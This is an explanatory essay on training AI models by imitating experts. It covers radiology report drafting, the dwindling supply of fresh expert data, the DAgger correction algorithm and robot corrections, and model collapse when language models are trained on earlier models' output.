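# What happens to models that imitate experts when the supply of new expert work runs down

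## What a model trained on experts' work takes from them

Many AI systems learn a skill by imitating experts. Developers collect records of skilled people's work, such as translations, diagnoses or answers to programming questions, and train a model to reproduce it. Experts supply both the records used to train the first version and the newer records that later versions need. Trouble can start once the model is good enough to take over part of the work, because experts then either produce records influenced by the model or stop producing them.

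### From unaided reports to unread scans

A radiologist looks at an X-ray and dictates a short report on what it shows, and the hospital files both. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on such files from a 12-hospital academic health system. The model drafts a report from an X-ray, one earlier image for comparison, some clinical details and the name of the radiologist who will read the X-ray. The name is useful because the model estimates what that radiologist would write, which is a narrower task than working out what is wrong with the patient.

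*Fresh expert data* are recent records of practitioners' work that no model influenced, such as reports that radiologists dictate from scratch. An archive of these reports is the natural starting point for a first model.

Once the model is in use, the archive starts to include *model-influenced data*, which is work by people who saw, edited or relied on a model's output. In the health system that Huang and colleagues studied, a draft reached the reporting software within seconds of the X-ray, and some of the radiologists began to check and edit drafts instead of dictating reports. The model's influence can be large. For the median chest X-ray, radiologists made 31 word changes for every 100 words in the draft, so at least two-thirds of the drafted words remained in the final report. (For other parts of the body, the figure was 63 changes.) The radiologists might have chosen most of those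 words anyway, but the signed reports alone can't show whether they would have. A cleaner comparison needs a design like the one in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, where two junior radiologists reported separately on each patient's scans, one starting from a model's draft and the other without it.

Much of radiology is now heading into this middle stage. Rad AI, which sells AI reporting software, expects its products to reach 20% of the US market, or more than 80 million examinations a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026). That is a seller's projection, and some tools are less far along. Aidoc's First Read, which drafts whole reports directly from the images, was still investigational at the end of November 2026, according to Imaging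 Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

In the last stage, few radiologists read scans. The head of New York City's public hospital system has asked fellow hospital chiefs why they shouldn't press for rules that let AI read images "without a radiologist", Radiology Business reported in *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace radiologists with AI*. Radiologists would then give second opinions on the images that the AI flagged as abnormal. The reports on all other scans would be *synthetic data*, which a model produces with no human contribution to the individual item. A limited version already exists. In 2022 European regulators approved software from Oxipit that reviews chest X-rays and writes the report by itself when they look healthy, according to Fortune (2024).

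These kinds of data are a little less distinct than their definitions suggest. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes turning about 6.5 million imaging studies into some 18 million training conversations, apparently with the help of unnamed generator models. A model may have worded such a conversation even though a radiologist made the diagnosis in it. For most purposes, the useful question is which part of the record a person decided.

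Suppose the hospital trains a replacement model on everything in its archive. If the archive includes the old model's drafts, edited or not, the new model learns partly from the old model's output. Each round of training in such a series is a *generation*. *Model collapse* is the loss of variety and accuracy that can build up over generations of training on model output. Huang and colleagues' system logged each draft next to the final report. Logs like these would at least let a hospital separate the fresh reports from the influenced ones, which it couldn't do if it had kept only the signed text.

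### How imitation training works

The basic method is simple. Engineers give the model a case and compare its prediction with the expert's recorded response. They then adjust the model's internal numbers so that this response becomes more probable the next time a similar case comes up. Roboticists know the method as behavioural cloning. For language models the usual name is supervised fine-tuning, and Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, treat the two as one procedure. With $n$ recorded cases $x_i$ and expert responses $y_i$, training looks for the model $\pi$ that makes this average penalty as small as possible:

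$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\pi(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the expert's response. The model predicts a report one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the penalties for each token add up. Suppose the radiologist wrote "no fracture", and after "no" the model gives "fracture" a probability of 0.2. The penalty for that word is $-\ln 0.2$, or about 1.61. If an adjustment raises the probability to 0.5, the penalty drops to about 0.69. Because the probabilities of all possible next words must sum to one, those of the other words fall by a total of 0.3. After such adjustments over millions of reports, the model's drafts begin to look like a radiologist's.

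It helps to see what the formula rewards when experts disagree. Take a hundred films that look alike to the model. In ninety cases the radiologist wrote "no fracture" and in ten "possible hairline fracture". If the model gives the majority reading a probability $p$ and the minority reading the rest, the average penalty is

$$-0.9\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.9$. The best possible imitator reproduces the split. Now suppose that follow-up scans showed a fracture in all hundred patients. The penalty comes out exactly the same, because nothing in it refers to the fracture, only to what people wrote. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) puts the underlying assumption plainly: behavioural cloning supposes that the expert acts optimally, so that the demonstrations themselves show the correct action.

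Training a model to imitate experts assumes that their recorded judgments are good. That is often true, which is why imitation is so useful. Nobody has to write down what makes a shadow on a lung suspicious, because the model can learn it from how radiologists have read past scans. But the model is only as good as the records, including those made after it has begun to influence them.

### What experts go on supplying

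The formula shows three places where the developers still need their experts, however large the archive is.

A model trained on experts' work can learn rare cases badly because training reduces its average penalty for errors. A finding that occurs in one scan out of 10,000 has a weight of only one in 10,000. If the model did badly on every such scan, with an extra penalty of 5 each time, the average would rise by 0.0005, which is easy to miss among the normal fluctuations of training. Statisticians call the thinly populated regions of a dataset its *tails*. In radiology, the tails contain uncommon diseases and common diseases with unusual appearances, and patients with these conditions need a good reader more than most patients do. Mall and colleagues use oversampling, which means showing the model under-represented conditions more often than they occur. This corrects the weighting but doesn't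 add variety. If a model sees twenty examples of a rare tumour fifty times each, it still has only twenty examples to learn from, and getting more requires somebody to recognise the tumour in new patients.

Corrections are a different kind of supply. During imitation training the preceding words in a report are always the radiologist's own, whereas in use they are the model's, mistakes included. An archive of good reports contains nothing about what to do after a bad sentence that no radiologist would have written. Zhang and colleagues describe the alternative, *online* imitation learning, in which the learner first produces a response of its own and then asks the expert about that response. In the mathematics, the average now runs over what the learner tends to do, where before it ran over what the expert tends to do. (Their experts are mostly other language models, which can report a probability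 for any text instantly. A radiologist's edit carries more information and costs far more.)

Experts produce corrections as a by-product of their ordinary work when they edit drafts. In *The Capability Transfer*, a working paper on how AI changes the make-up of firms, Catrinescu (2026) lists training on corrected drafts as one way an expert's judgement passes into a tool, but concedes that nobody has measured how fast this happens. A radiologist who changes "no fracture" to "hairline fracture" also leaves a record of the correction, but if the radiologist leaves "no fracture" unchanged, the record looks the same whether they examined the bone carefully or skipped to the next patient.

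A model also needs new expert work because the world changes. No report written before late 2019 describes the lungs of a patient with Covid-19, and older work is equally uninformative about a newly approved drug or a programming library whose latest version has renamed half its functions. A large enough archive will include cases of a rare disease, but no archive of older work can include a new one. Someone has to work out how to respond to an unfamiliar case before a model has anything to imitate. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) includes this ability to respond to novel situations in its definition of the expertise that a profession holds in common, along with the ability to recognise errors in automated output. A model that misses such updates will *drift*, meaning that the gap between what it does and what is correct will grow. Drift can also occur when a model's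 own errors compound.

### How the supply can fail

The supply of expert data shrinks most obviously when experts retire or employers stop hiring. Lovett argues that a stop in hiring is hard to see while it is happening. A firm that abolishes its junior posts keeps its senior people, who go on catching the model's errors, so everything looks stable until they retire and nobody has been trained to replace them. Each firm also has a reason to let other firms pay for training. Lovett predicts that a whole profession could be depleted this way, but says this has not yet been observed. Radiology doesn't show it so far. The number of radiologists in the United States has grown, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). In Britain the workforce grew by 4.7% in 2024, according to Royal College of Radiologists figures cited by Mall and colleagues, but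 demand for imaging grew by 8%.

Judging by those British figures, a more likely route is that radiologists keep their jobs but rely on the model. A ready draft becomes more tempting as the number of scans per radiologist rises each year. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes a possible result, in which a specialist who consistently defers becomes "a passive conduit for algorithmic decisions" and eventually loses the skill needed to challenge them. The model influences the records as soon as specialists start editing its drafts. Clinicians might later lose the ability to work unaided, known as *deskilling*, but whether they do has to be measured. Neither effect is visible in a count of reports. The archive keeps growing and a qualified person signs every report, but it may contain almost no new expert data.

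Practitioners can also keep their skills and work without any model, but stop recording or publishing what they do. A hospital radiologist can hardly avoid writing reports, but those reports need not be published. Radiologists report on knees and wrists every day, yet Huang and colleagues remark on the lack of datasets that pair musculoskeletal X-rays with their reports. Programmers are freer still, since one who fixes an obscure bug has no duty to tell anyone. If the explanation never reaches a public page, a model trained on public pages gains nothing from it.

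The distinction matters because some remedies are much faster than others. If the work exists and only the record is missing, money or a data-sharing agreement can restore the supply within months. If practitioners rely on the model, a hospital can set aside some scans for them to read without it, though this takes longer, and it should do so while its staff still read well. If the practitioners have gone, the supply returns only as fast as new ones can train, and they need teachers to do that.

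### What else could do the job

Experts are valuable to a model's developers because they know, more often than others, which response is right. Sometimes developers can get that information from another source. A *verifier* is anything that tests whether an output is right, such as the rules of a game, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a biopsy, or an expert's judgement. With a good verifier, developers can do without demonstrations for part of the training. The model tries many responses, and the developers reinforce those that pass. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book on this kind of training, lists typical tests for language models, including running a program's unit tests and checking for an exact match with a known answer.

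*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) sorts the evidence a profession can use to check work into three kinds. The first is available without specialists, such as elementary tests and outcomes that anybody can observe. The second comes from an external checker, which may become unavailable. The third is human expertise, which an organisation has less reason to maintain as its other tools improve. A hospital that depended on an outside checker could therefore find, if the checker failed, that it had let its own readers' skills decline.

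Anyone who trains models on experts' work therefore needs to ask what else, if anything, can do the experts' job, and to answer separately for rare cases, corrections and new practice, since a substitute may work for one and be useless for another. For example, a biopsy can correct a model that mistook a harmless shadow for cancer, whatever the radiologist wrote. Biopsies are much less useful for correcting missed cancers, because a patient whose scan came back normal is unlikely to have a biopsy.

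## A driving simulator: why a learner needs its teacher to keep correcting it

The standard demonstration of why a model needs corrections as well as recordings uses a racing game. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a kart in Super Tux Kart by copying a human player. The track floats in space and the kart can fall off at any point, so they measured success in falls per lap.

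### How a copied driver leaves the track

The kart moved at a fixed speed. Five times a second, the program took an image of the screen, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and computed a joystick position as a weighted sum of the colour values. Its training data paired such images with the joystick positions the human had chosen.

A competent player stays near the middle of the track, so nearly all the training images show the view from there. Suppose the program turns slightly too late into a bend. The kart is now further out than the player would have been, and the screen shows a view that the player never saw. The program still has to produce a joystick position, but nothing in its training taught it to steer back towards the middle from this view. If it gets the position wrong again, the kart moves further out, the view becomes even less familiar, and after a few more steps like this the kart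 falls off the track.

A program that sorts X-rays doesn't have this problem. If it misreads one patient's film, the next patient's film is the same as it would have been anyway. The usual statistical guarantees for supervised learning rely on this, because they assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. In driving, each output helps to determine the next input. (Drafting a report word by word is more like driving.)

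Ross and Bagnell, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), had already worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the imitator $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert meets, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ is there because the imitator has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and the other because that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, which is 20 seconds of driving, the extra cost can be as high as 100, or a failure at every step. That is a ceiling. For a more realistic figure, suppose the imitator has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake and gets everything wrong from then on. The expected number of wrong steps is

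$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right) \approx 37$$

If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number would be 1.

### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works like this:

1. The expert drives, and the engineers train a first model on the recording.
2. The model drives, mistakes included.
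3. The expert labels each situation that the model reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The engineers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new model on the whole set.

The engineers repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the model that does best in validation. Step 3 is an odd job for a person, who has to give the right steering for a kart that follows the model's steering instead. In early rounds, the engineers can let the expert make some of the driving decisions, so that the data don't fill up with situations that only a very bad model would reach.

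The gain comes from measuring $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine the expert driving all $T$ steps, and then hand the steps over to the learner one at a time. Each handover adds at most $u$ when the learner errs, so the total is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

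With the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most 1 when $u = 1$ and at most 5 when $u = 5$. If a single mistake can ruin the whole drive, $u$ is 100 and the bound is no better than the original one. The improvement therefore depends on the expert being able to recover from a mistake, as a driver can quickly do after drifting from the middle of the track but cannot do after going over a cliff.

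DAgger's guarantee has this linear form plus a constant, provided that the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $uT$ and the training method is "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The $\varepsilon$ in the guarantee is that best model's loss on all the situations gathered. If no model of the chosen type can handle both ordinary driving and recoveries, $\varepsilon$ stays large and the guarantee is weak.

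Ross and colleagues ran 20 rounds in the racing game, each one lap long, or about 1,000 labelled images. A program trained only on the human's own laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were so similar. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which randomly mixes the models from successive rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds, and never after 15. These results are for one track and a very simple model, but the methods used similar amounts of labelled data, so the difference came mostly from which situations the labels covered.

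In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert played too well to show the imitator everything it needed. The expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The imitator therefore had no example of what to do when standing right against one, and it often got stuck there. A less skilled expert would have supplied those examples through its own mistakes. DAgger supplied them by having the expert label the positions where Mario got stuck in the early rounds.

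Continued correction helps less when a model's outputs have less influence on its later inputs. Ross and colleagues trained models to read handwritten words letter by letter, using the previous letter as a clue. The model trained the ordinary way got 83.6% of letters right, and the one trained with DAgger got 85.5%. A misread letter gives the model a wrong clue about the next one, but it doesn't change the next letter's image.

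### When recordings are enough

The quadratic bound has long been the main theoretical argument for interactive teaching. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it is too pessimistic for models trained with the usual logarithmic penalty. They assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the set $\Pi$ of candidate models includes a perfect copy of the expert, and that the model uses the same parameters at every step. If the engineers have $n$ recorded runs, and the total reward of a run lies between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the imitator falls short of the expert by no more than

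$$\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the task appears only through $R$. If each step can earn up to one point, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows linearly, as it does with DAgger. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate models, no interactive method can do better on every problem.

Their proof measures disagreement over a whole run. Until the first disagreement, the learner and the expert are in exactly the same situations, so they are equally likely to disagree somewhere in a run whichever of them is driving. Moving from the expert's situations to the learner's therefore adds no further error. This is consistent with the older bound, which takes the error rate per step as given, whereas Foster and colleagues calculate how much a model can learn from a given number of recordings.

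The theorem assumes that the learner can copy the expert perfectly, which is a strong assumption. This was always possible in Foster and colleagues' experiments because the expert and the imitator were neural networks of the same design. A weighted sum of pixel colours almost certainly can't reproduce a human driver, so the theorem wouldn't apply to the racing game. When a perfect copy isn't possible, errors can again grow with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues also describe cases where interaction helps for a different reason. An expert's first move may be very hard to imitate but a bad first move easy to correct, so a learner that can ask the expert questions needs to learn only the correction.

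The kind of action also matters, because a model that chooses words from a fixed list can match the expert exactly, while one that chooses a steering angle will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task if the imitator is smooth and deterministic, even in systems where disturbances normally die out. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings is safe. In stable systems, engineers can reduce the danger by having the model commit to several actions at a time, or by collecting expert data with enough natural variation. These results describe worst cases. Foster and colleagues' simulated walking robot also had continuous actions, but its shortfall didn't grow with the length of the walk.

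The theory is therefore fairly reassuring about compounding errors in a model that writes reports, provided the model can match the expert and new cases resemble the old ones. It is much less reassuring about robots.

### Robots that people correct

Robot engineers now routinely use human corrections, in a looser form than the original DAgger algorithm. In the version *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes for folding clothes, an operator watches the robot, takes over when it gets into an unsafe or clearly poor state, and guides it back. The operator supplies one recovery instead of the label for every state that DAgger requires. *RePO-VLA* (2026) adds that engineers shouldn't treat the moments before the takeover as expert work, since those moments show how the robot went wrong.

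*DreamVLA* (2026) gives a clean comparison between corrections and extra recordings, using four tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. The success rates were:

| Training data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 recorded runs | 0% | 51% | 59% | 0% |
| 800 recorded runs | 0% | 54% | 57% | 0% |
| 800 runs, including three rounds of DAgger | 54% | 60% | 69% | 18% |

Quadrupling the recordings achieved almost nothing, much as extra laps had achieved nothing in the racing game.

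Corrections take a lot of an operator's time, though. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, trained a two-handed robot to pass a marker pen from one hand to the other. After 200 demonstrations, it succeeded in 10% of trials. Adding 50 corrections raised that to 65%, but another 50 raised it only to 70%. On all four tasks where an operator could take over from the robot, corrections helped more than the same number of extra demonstrations. But 100 corrections took about 3.9 hours of an operator's time, compared with 2.0 hours for 100 demonstrations, so the advantage of corrections is smaller per hour than per example.

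Zhu and colleagues raised the robot's success rate from 70% to 100% with reinforcement learning, in which the robot tried small variations and the operator only recorded whether each attempt succeeded. This took 1.2 hours per 100 attempts. The method did little for models that started below about 20% success and helped consistently above about 50%, so people had to bring the robot to a reasonable standard first.

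A few corrections can greatly improve a robot's performance on a narrow task. In *FlowDAgger* (2026), ten corrections raised a robot's success at packing a toolbox from 13% to 80%. The need for corrections can also fall quickly. *Recova* (2026) taught a robot to draw a mahjong tile, and people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. Those are small numbers of episodes, and the task stayed the same throughout.

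The original demonstrations still matter when robots learn from corrections. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), two rounds of corrections raised a robot's average progress on folding a box and hanging up a jacket from 6.82% to 79.77%. The figure was still 73.41% without the human demonstrations in the final training set, but the corrected runs in that set came from robots that had first learned from those demonstrations. Without that start, successful runs would have been hard to collect.

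Robots can learn some tasks without corrections after the initial demonstrations. In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) got a robot to fold a T-shirt to a strict standard 97% of the time, using two rounds of 600 attempts and no corrections. For assembling cardboard boxes, they used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with interventions in each round, and after two rounds the robot assembled roughly twice as many boxes per hour. People still judged whether the attempts had succeeded, whereas in a game like Go the result follows automatically from the rules.

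### Teachers who vary

DAgger's theory takes the expert as the standard, so a label from a tired or careless expert counts as correct. Amin and colleagues likewise mark every human correction as a good action during training, which they call reasonable if experts always correct well. They concede that experts don't, because taking over is disruptive and even skilled operators can't guarantee consistent quality. *BEE* (2026) deals with this by estimating how consistent people's corrections are in each dimension of movement, and keeping the robot close to the human only where the corrections agree. It reached 91.2% average success, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods, although those differ from it in other ways too.

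*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) studies experts whose reliability changes while they work. In *learning to defer*, a system either answers a case itself or passes it to a person, ideally whenever the person is more likely to be right. Most such systems treat the person's reliability as fixed. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in an image-labelling dataset who had passed its attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

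Their system considers the time and whether the expert was right on earlier cases. With simulated experts that followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators, it beat standard deferral by 0.9 to 3.45 percentage points. On chest X-rays, it raised the AUROC, a measure of how well a system ranks diseased cases above healthy ones, from 0.792 to 0.837. Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so a hospital should expect a smaller gain. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' real answers, but with only 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

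Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Feedback on the expert's answers mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern, but the system gets this feedback only on cases it defers to the expert. If it rarely defers, it has almost no evidence that a tired expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback, which means using the expert on some cases the model could have handled alone.

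## Language models trained only on the previous model's text

In the racing game, the model's mistakes changed what it saw next. If developers train new models on an old model's output, the old model's mistakes also change what the new models learn. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, made this problem widely known. The researchers asked what would happen to future language models once earlier ones had written much of the text online. They tested an extreme case, in which each model learned only from text that the previous model had written.

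Researchers distinguish two stages of model collapse. In *early collapse*, a model loses information about the tails of the original data. In *late collapse*, its output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less. A model that drafts X-ray reports might first stop mentioning an uncommon tumour, and much later write nearly the same report for every patient. Early collapse is harder to notice because rare cases have little effect on average performance.

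### Where the errors come from

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three sources of error. The main one arises because every training set is finite. A finite sample rarely has exactly the same mix as its source, and it may leave out rare items. This error would disappear if the training set were infinite.

Limits on what the model can represent also cause errors, however much data there is. Suppose the data form two separate humps and the engineers fit a single bell curve. The curve will put a lot of probability in the gap between the humps, where there may be almost no data. If this is the only source of error, it won't get worse after the first generation, because a second bell curve can match the first one perfectly.

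The remaining source of error is imperfect training. Training usually adjusts a model in small steps, a method that favours some solutions over others, and the training objective may not quite match what the engineers want. A model could therefore miss the right answer even with unlimited data and the capacity to represent that answer.

These errors interact. A more flexible model may correct for the quirks of a sample, but it may also reproduce them in detail, in which case the next model learns them too.

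### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

In the simplest case, the only error comes from finite samples. The first model is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared distance from the mean. Each later model is a bell curve fitted only to $n$ values drawn from the one before it.

The maximum-likelihood fit is the curve that makes the sample most probable, which is also what the logarithmic penalty used to train language models rewards. Its mean is the sample average $\bar x$, and its variance is

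$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

This tends to be too small, because $\bar x$ sits in the middle of the sample and so is closer to the sampled values than $\mu$ is. The size of the shortfall follows from an identity:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)^2 = \hat\sigma^2 + (\bar x-\mu)^2$$

The left side equals $\sigma^2$ on average. The last term equals $\sigma^2/n$ on average, since that is the variance of a mean of $n$ independent values. The expected variance of the new curve is therefore $\sigma^2(1-1/n)$, and after $t$ generations it is

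$$\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}$$

With $n = 100$, an average of about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Most chains keep less than this, because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor and a few chains with large variances raise the average. The median chain keeps only about 13%.

The standard correction for the bias is to divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$. This keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance of a chain still collapses to zero with probability 1. The average across chains stays constant only because a shrinking share of them have increasingly large variances.

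Meanwhile the mean wanders, because each new mean is slightly off and nothing pulls it back towards the original. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this wandering, not the shrinking variance, makes the expected distance from the original curve grow without limit. A collapsed chain produces nearly the same, usually wrong, value every time.

This process is slow when the samples are large. With a million values per generation, the expected variance takes about 10,000 generations to fall by 1%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) finds that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size $n$.

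### How a rare case disappears

A rare case can disappear much sooner. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the next model learns from 1,000 samples. The chance that none of them contains the event is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

A model that estimates probabilities by counting will then give the event a probability of zero. It will never produce the event, so no later model in the chain can learn it. If the event survives, it can still be missing from the next generation's sample. Shumailov and colleagues show that, in the long run, only one outcome remains. The chance that a particular outcome is the one that remains equals its original probability, so this event has a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing.

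How long that takes depends on how often the event appears in the original data. These are the chances of loss for a model that counts, calculated with a formula from Suresh and colleagues. They apply when the event makes up a tiny share of the data and every generation's sample is the same size.

| Appearances in the original data | Lost after 1 generation | Lost within 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
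| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 2 | 14% | 71% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 42% |
| 20 | almost never | 3% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never |

The table doesn't include the total size of the dataset. If a hospital has two reports of a rare disease, adding a million reports on healthy chests would not reduce the risk.

Unlike models that only count, real language models give some probability to phrases they have never seen, so they don't necessarily lose a rare item the first time a sample omits it. This also lets them produce things that were never in the original data, which later models can learn too.

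### The experiment with OPT-125m

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about two million tokens. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average penalty per token. Lower perplexity means that the model predicts the text better. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m's perplexity on WikiText-2 was 115 before any further training and 34 after training on the real articles.

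The researchers made the next generation's data by cutting the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and having the model continue each block for another 64. A perfect model would have reproduced the original articles, but this one produced an imitation of the same size, which they used to train the next model. They continued to the ninth generation, ran the whole series five times, and always tested the models on real Wikipedia text.

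One version of the experiment kept none of the original text for later training, and the later models' perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse than the first model's 34. In the other version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. The chart of perplexities for this version runs from 32 to 42, compared with 35 to 60 for the version without original data. The models with some original data also made ten passes through their training set instead of five, which may account for part of the difference. Still, a small share of human text seems to have prevented most of the damage, and later researchers tested what happens when developers keep all of it.

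Even the stricter version used some human writing. In every generation, the prompts came from the original articles, and the researchers used real text to choose the best model to carry forward. They note that collapse could be more pronounced without that selection.

Whether these results count as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. They read the chart in an earlier version of the *Nature* paper as showing that perplexity rose, then fell to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This isn't collapse if the term means that errors grow without limit, but it is if the term means that models start to produce text unlike anything in the original data.

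Text from later models became both more uniform and stranger. Shumailov and colleagues used the first model to score how predictable that text was. More and more of it scored as very predictable, but a growing amount was text the first model would almost never have produced.

One prompt was a passage about who designed medieval church towers. The first model continued with a fluent paragraph on revival architecture that misdated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The next model wrote about St Peter's Basilica, "in Rome or St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires". By the fifth generation the output was a list of languages, and by the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The facts were unreliable from the start, but this was harder to notice in the first model's paragraph than in the ninth's.

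### How much of the collapse came from the method

Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with five-way beam search, which probably made the problem worse. Beam search keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returns the most probable one at the end. The bell-curve calculation assumes random sampling, in which unlikely values appear as often as their probability implies. Beam search mostly leaves out unlikely text, so it trims the tails in every generation of models, whatever the sample size.

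*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) showed that beam search produces generic and repetitive text even when nobody trains a model on the result. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) compared several ways of generating text over ten generations. Beam search and always choosing the most probable word caused the worst collapse, which then levelled off. With random sampling, models declined more steadily, and a version that slightly favoured probable words still led to a 70% fall in diversity.

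Shumailov and colleagues tested whether repetition alone explained their result by penalising repeated text. The models then produced less suitable continuations, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. Repetition alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test doesn't separate the effect of beam search from that of recursive training.

A software setting can also make collapse look faster than it is. Programs that sample text use a stream of random numbers determined by a starting number, the *seed*. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own output. When every request in every generation used the same seed, sampling favoured the same words each time, and training then made those words more probable. In one model, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98% to 15% in three generations. The share ended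 at about 95% when they changed the seed between generations, and stayed above 99% when each request had its own seed.

With separate seeds, five of Liu and Han's eight models deteriorated slowly, as the theory predicts. The other three still became incoherent within three generations. Counting distinct phrases didn't reveal this, because nonsense rarely repeats exactly. Beam search normally uses no random numbers, so the seed is unlikely to explain the *Nature* result, which Liu and Han did not test. They found signs of the same fault in data released by another published study, so some reports of very fast collapse may need checking.

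### Fluent answers with the wrong facts

A model's perplexity is a poor guide to whether its statements are true. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, measured accuracy and fluency separately. They started with Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-following Google model with about a billion parameters. In each generation, they lightly trained it on 8,000 short passages based on WikiText-2. A model had written 25%, 50% or 100% of these passages. They then asked it 100 exam questions in each of five subjects, including geography and world religions.

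They describe three stages. The model first answers correctly, then keeps answering in the right form but gets more facts wrong, and finally does about as well as guessing and writes text that doesn't make sense. With 25% synthetic text, the middle stage began late. With 50% it began earlier, and with 100% the model passed through it quickly and broke down.

The middle stage is the most dangerous for users. One question asked what the Spanish wanted in the Americas. With 25% synthetic text, the fourth-generation model gave the right answer, territorial expansion, with a probability of 0.945. The sixth-generation model said that they wanted to escape oppression at home, with a probability of 0.936. Nothing in the form of the answer or in the model's confidence would have warned a user about the change. (This example has a flaw. In the series with 100% synthetic text, the answer was already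 wrong before any training, although all three series should have started from the same model.)

Some automatic measures were also misleading. Between the fifth and tenth generations, models trained on 100% synthetic text still predicted their own writing well, but their predictions of real text got worse. A score for agreement with the correct answers even rose near the end, because long stretches of gibberish happened to share words with those answers. The form of the question also affected how soon accuracy fell. In US history, with 50% synthetic text, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing by the sixth generation when the prompt included worked examples, but only around the eighth when it asked for a short answer.

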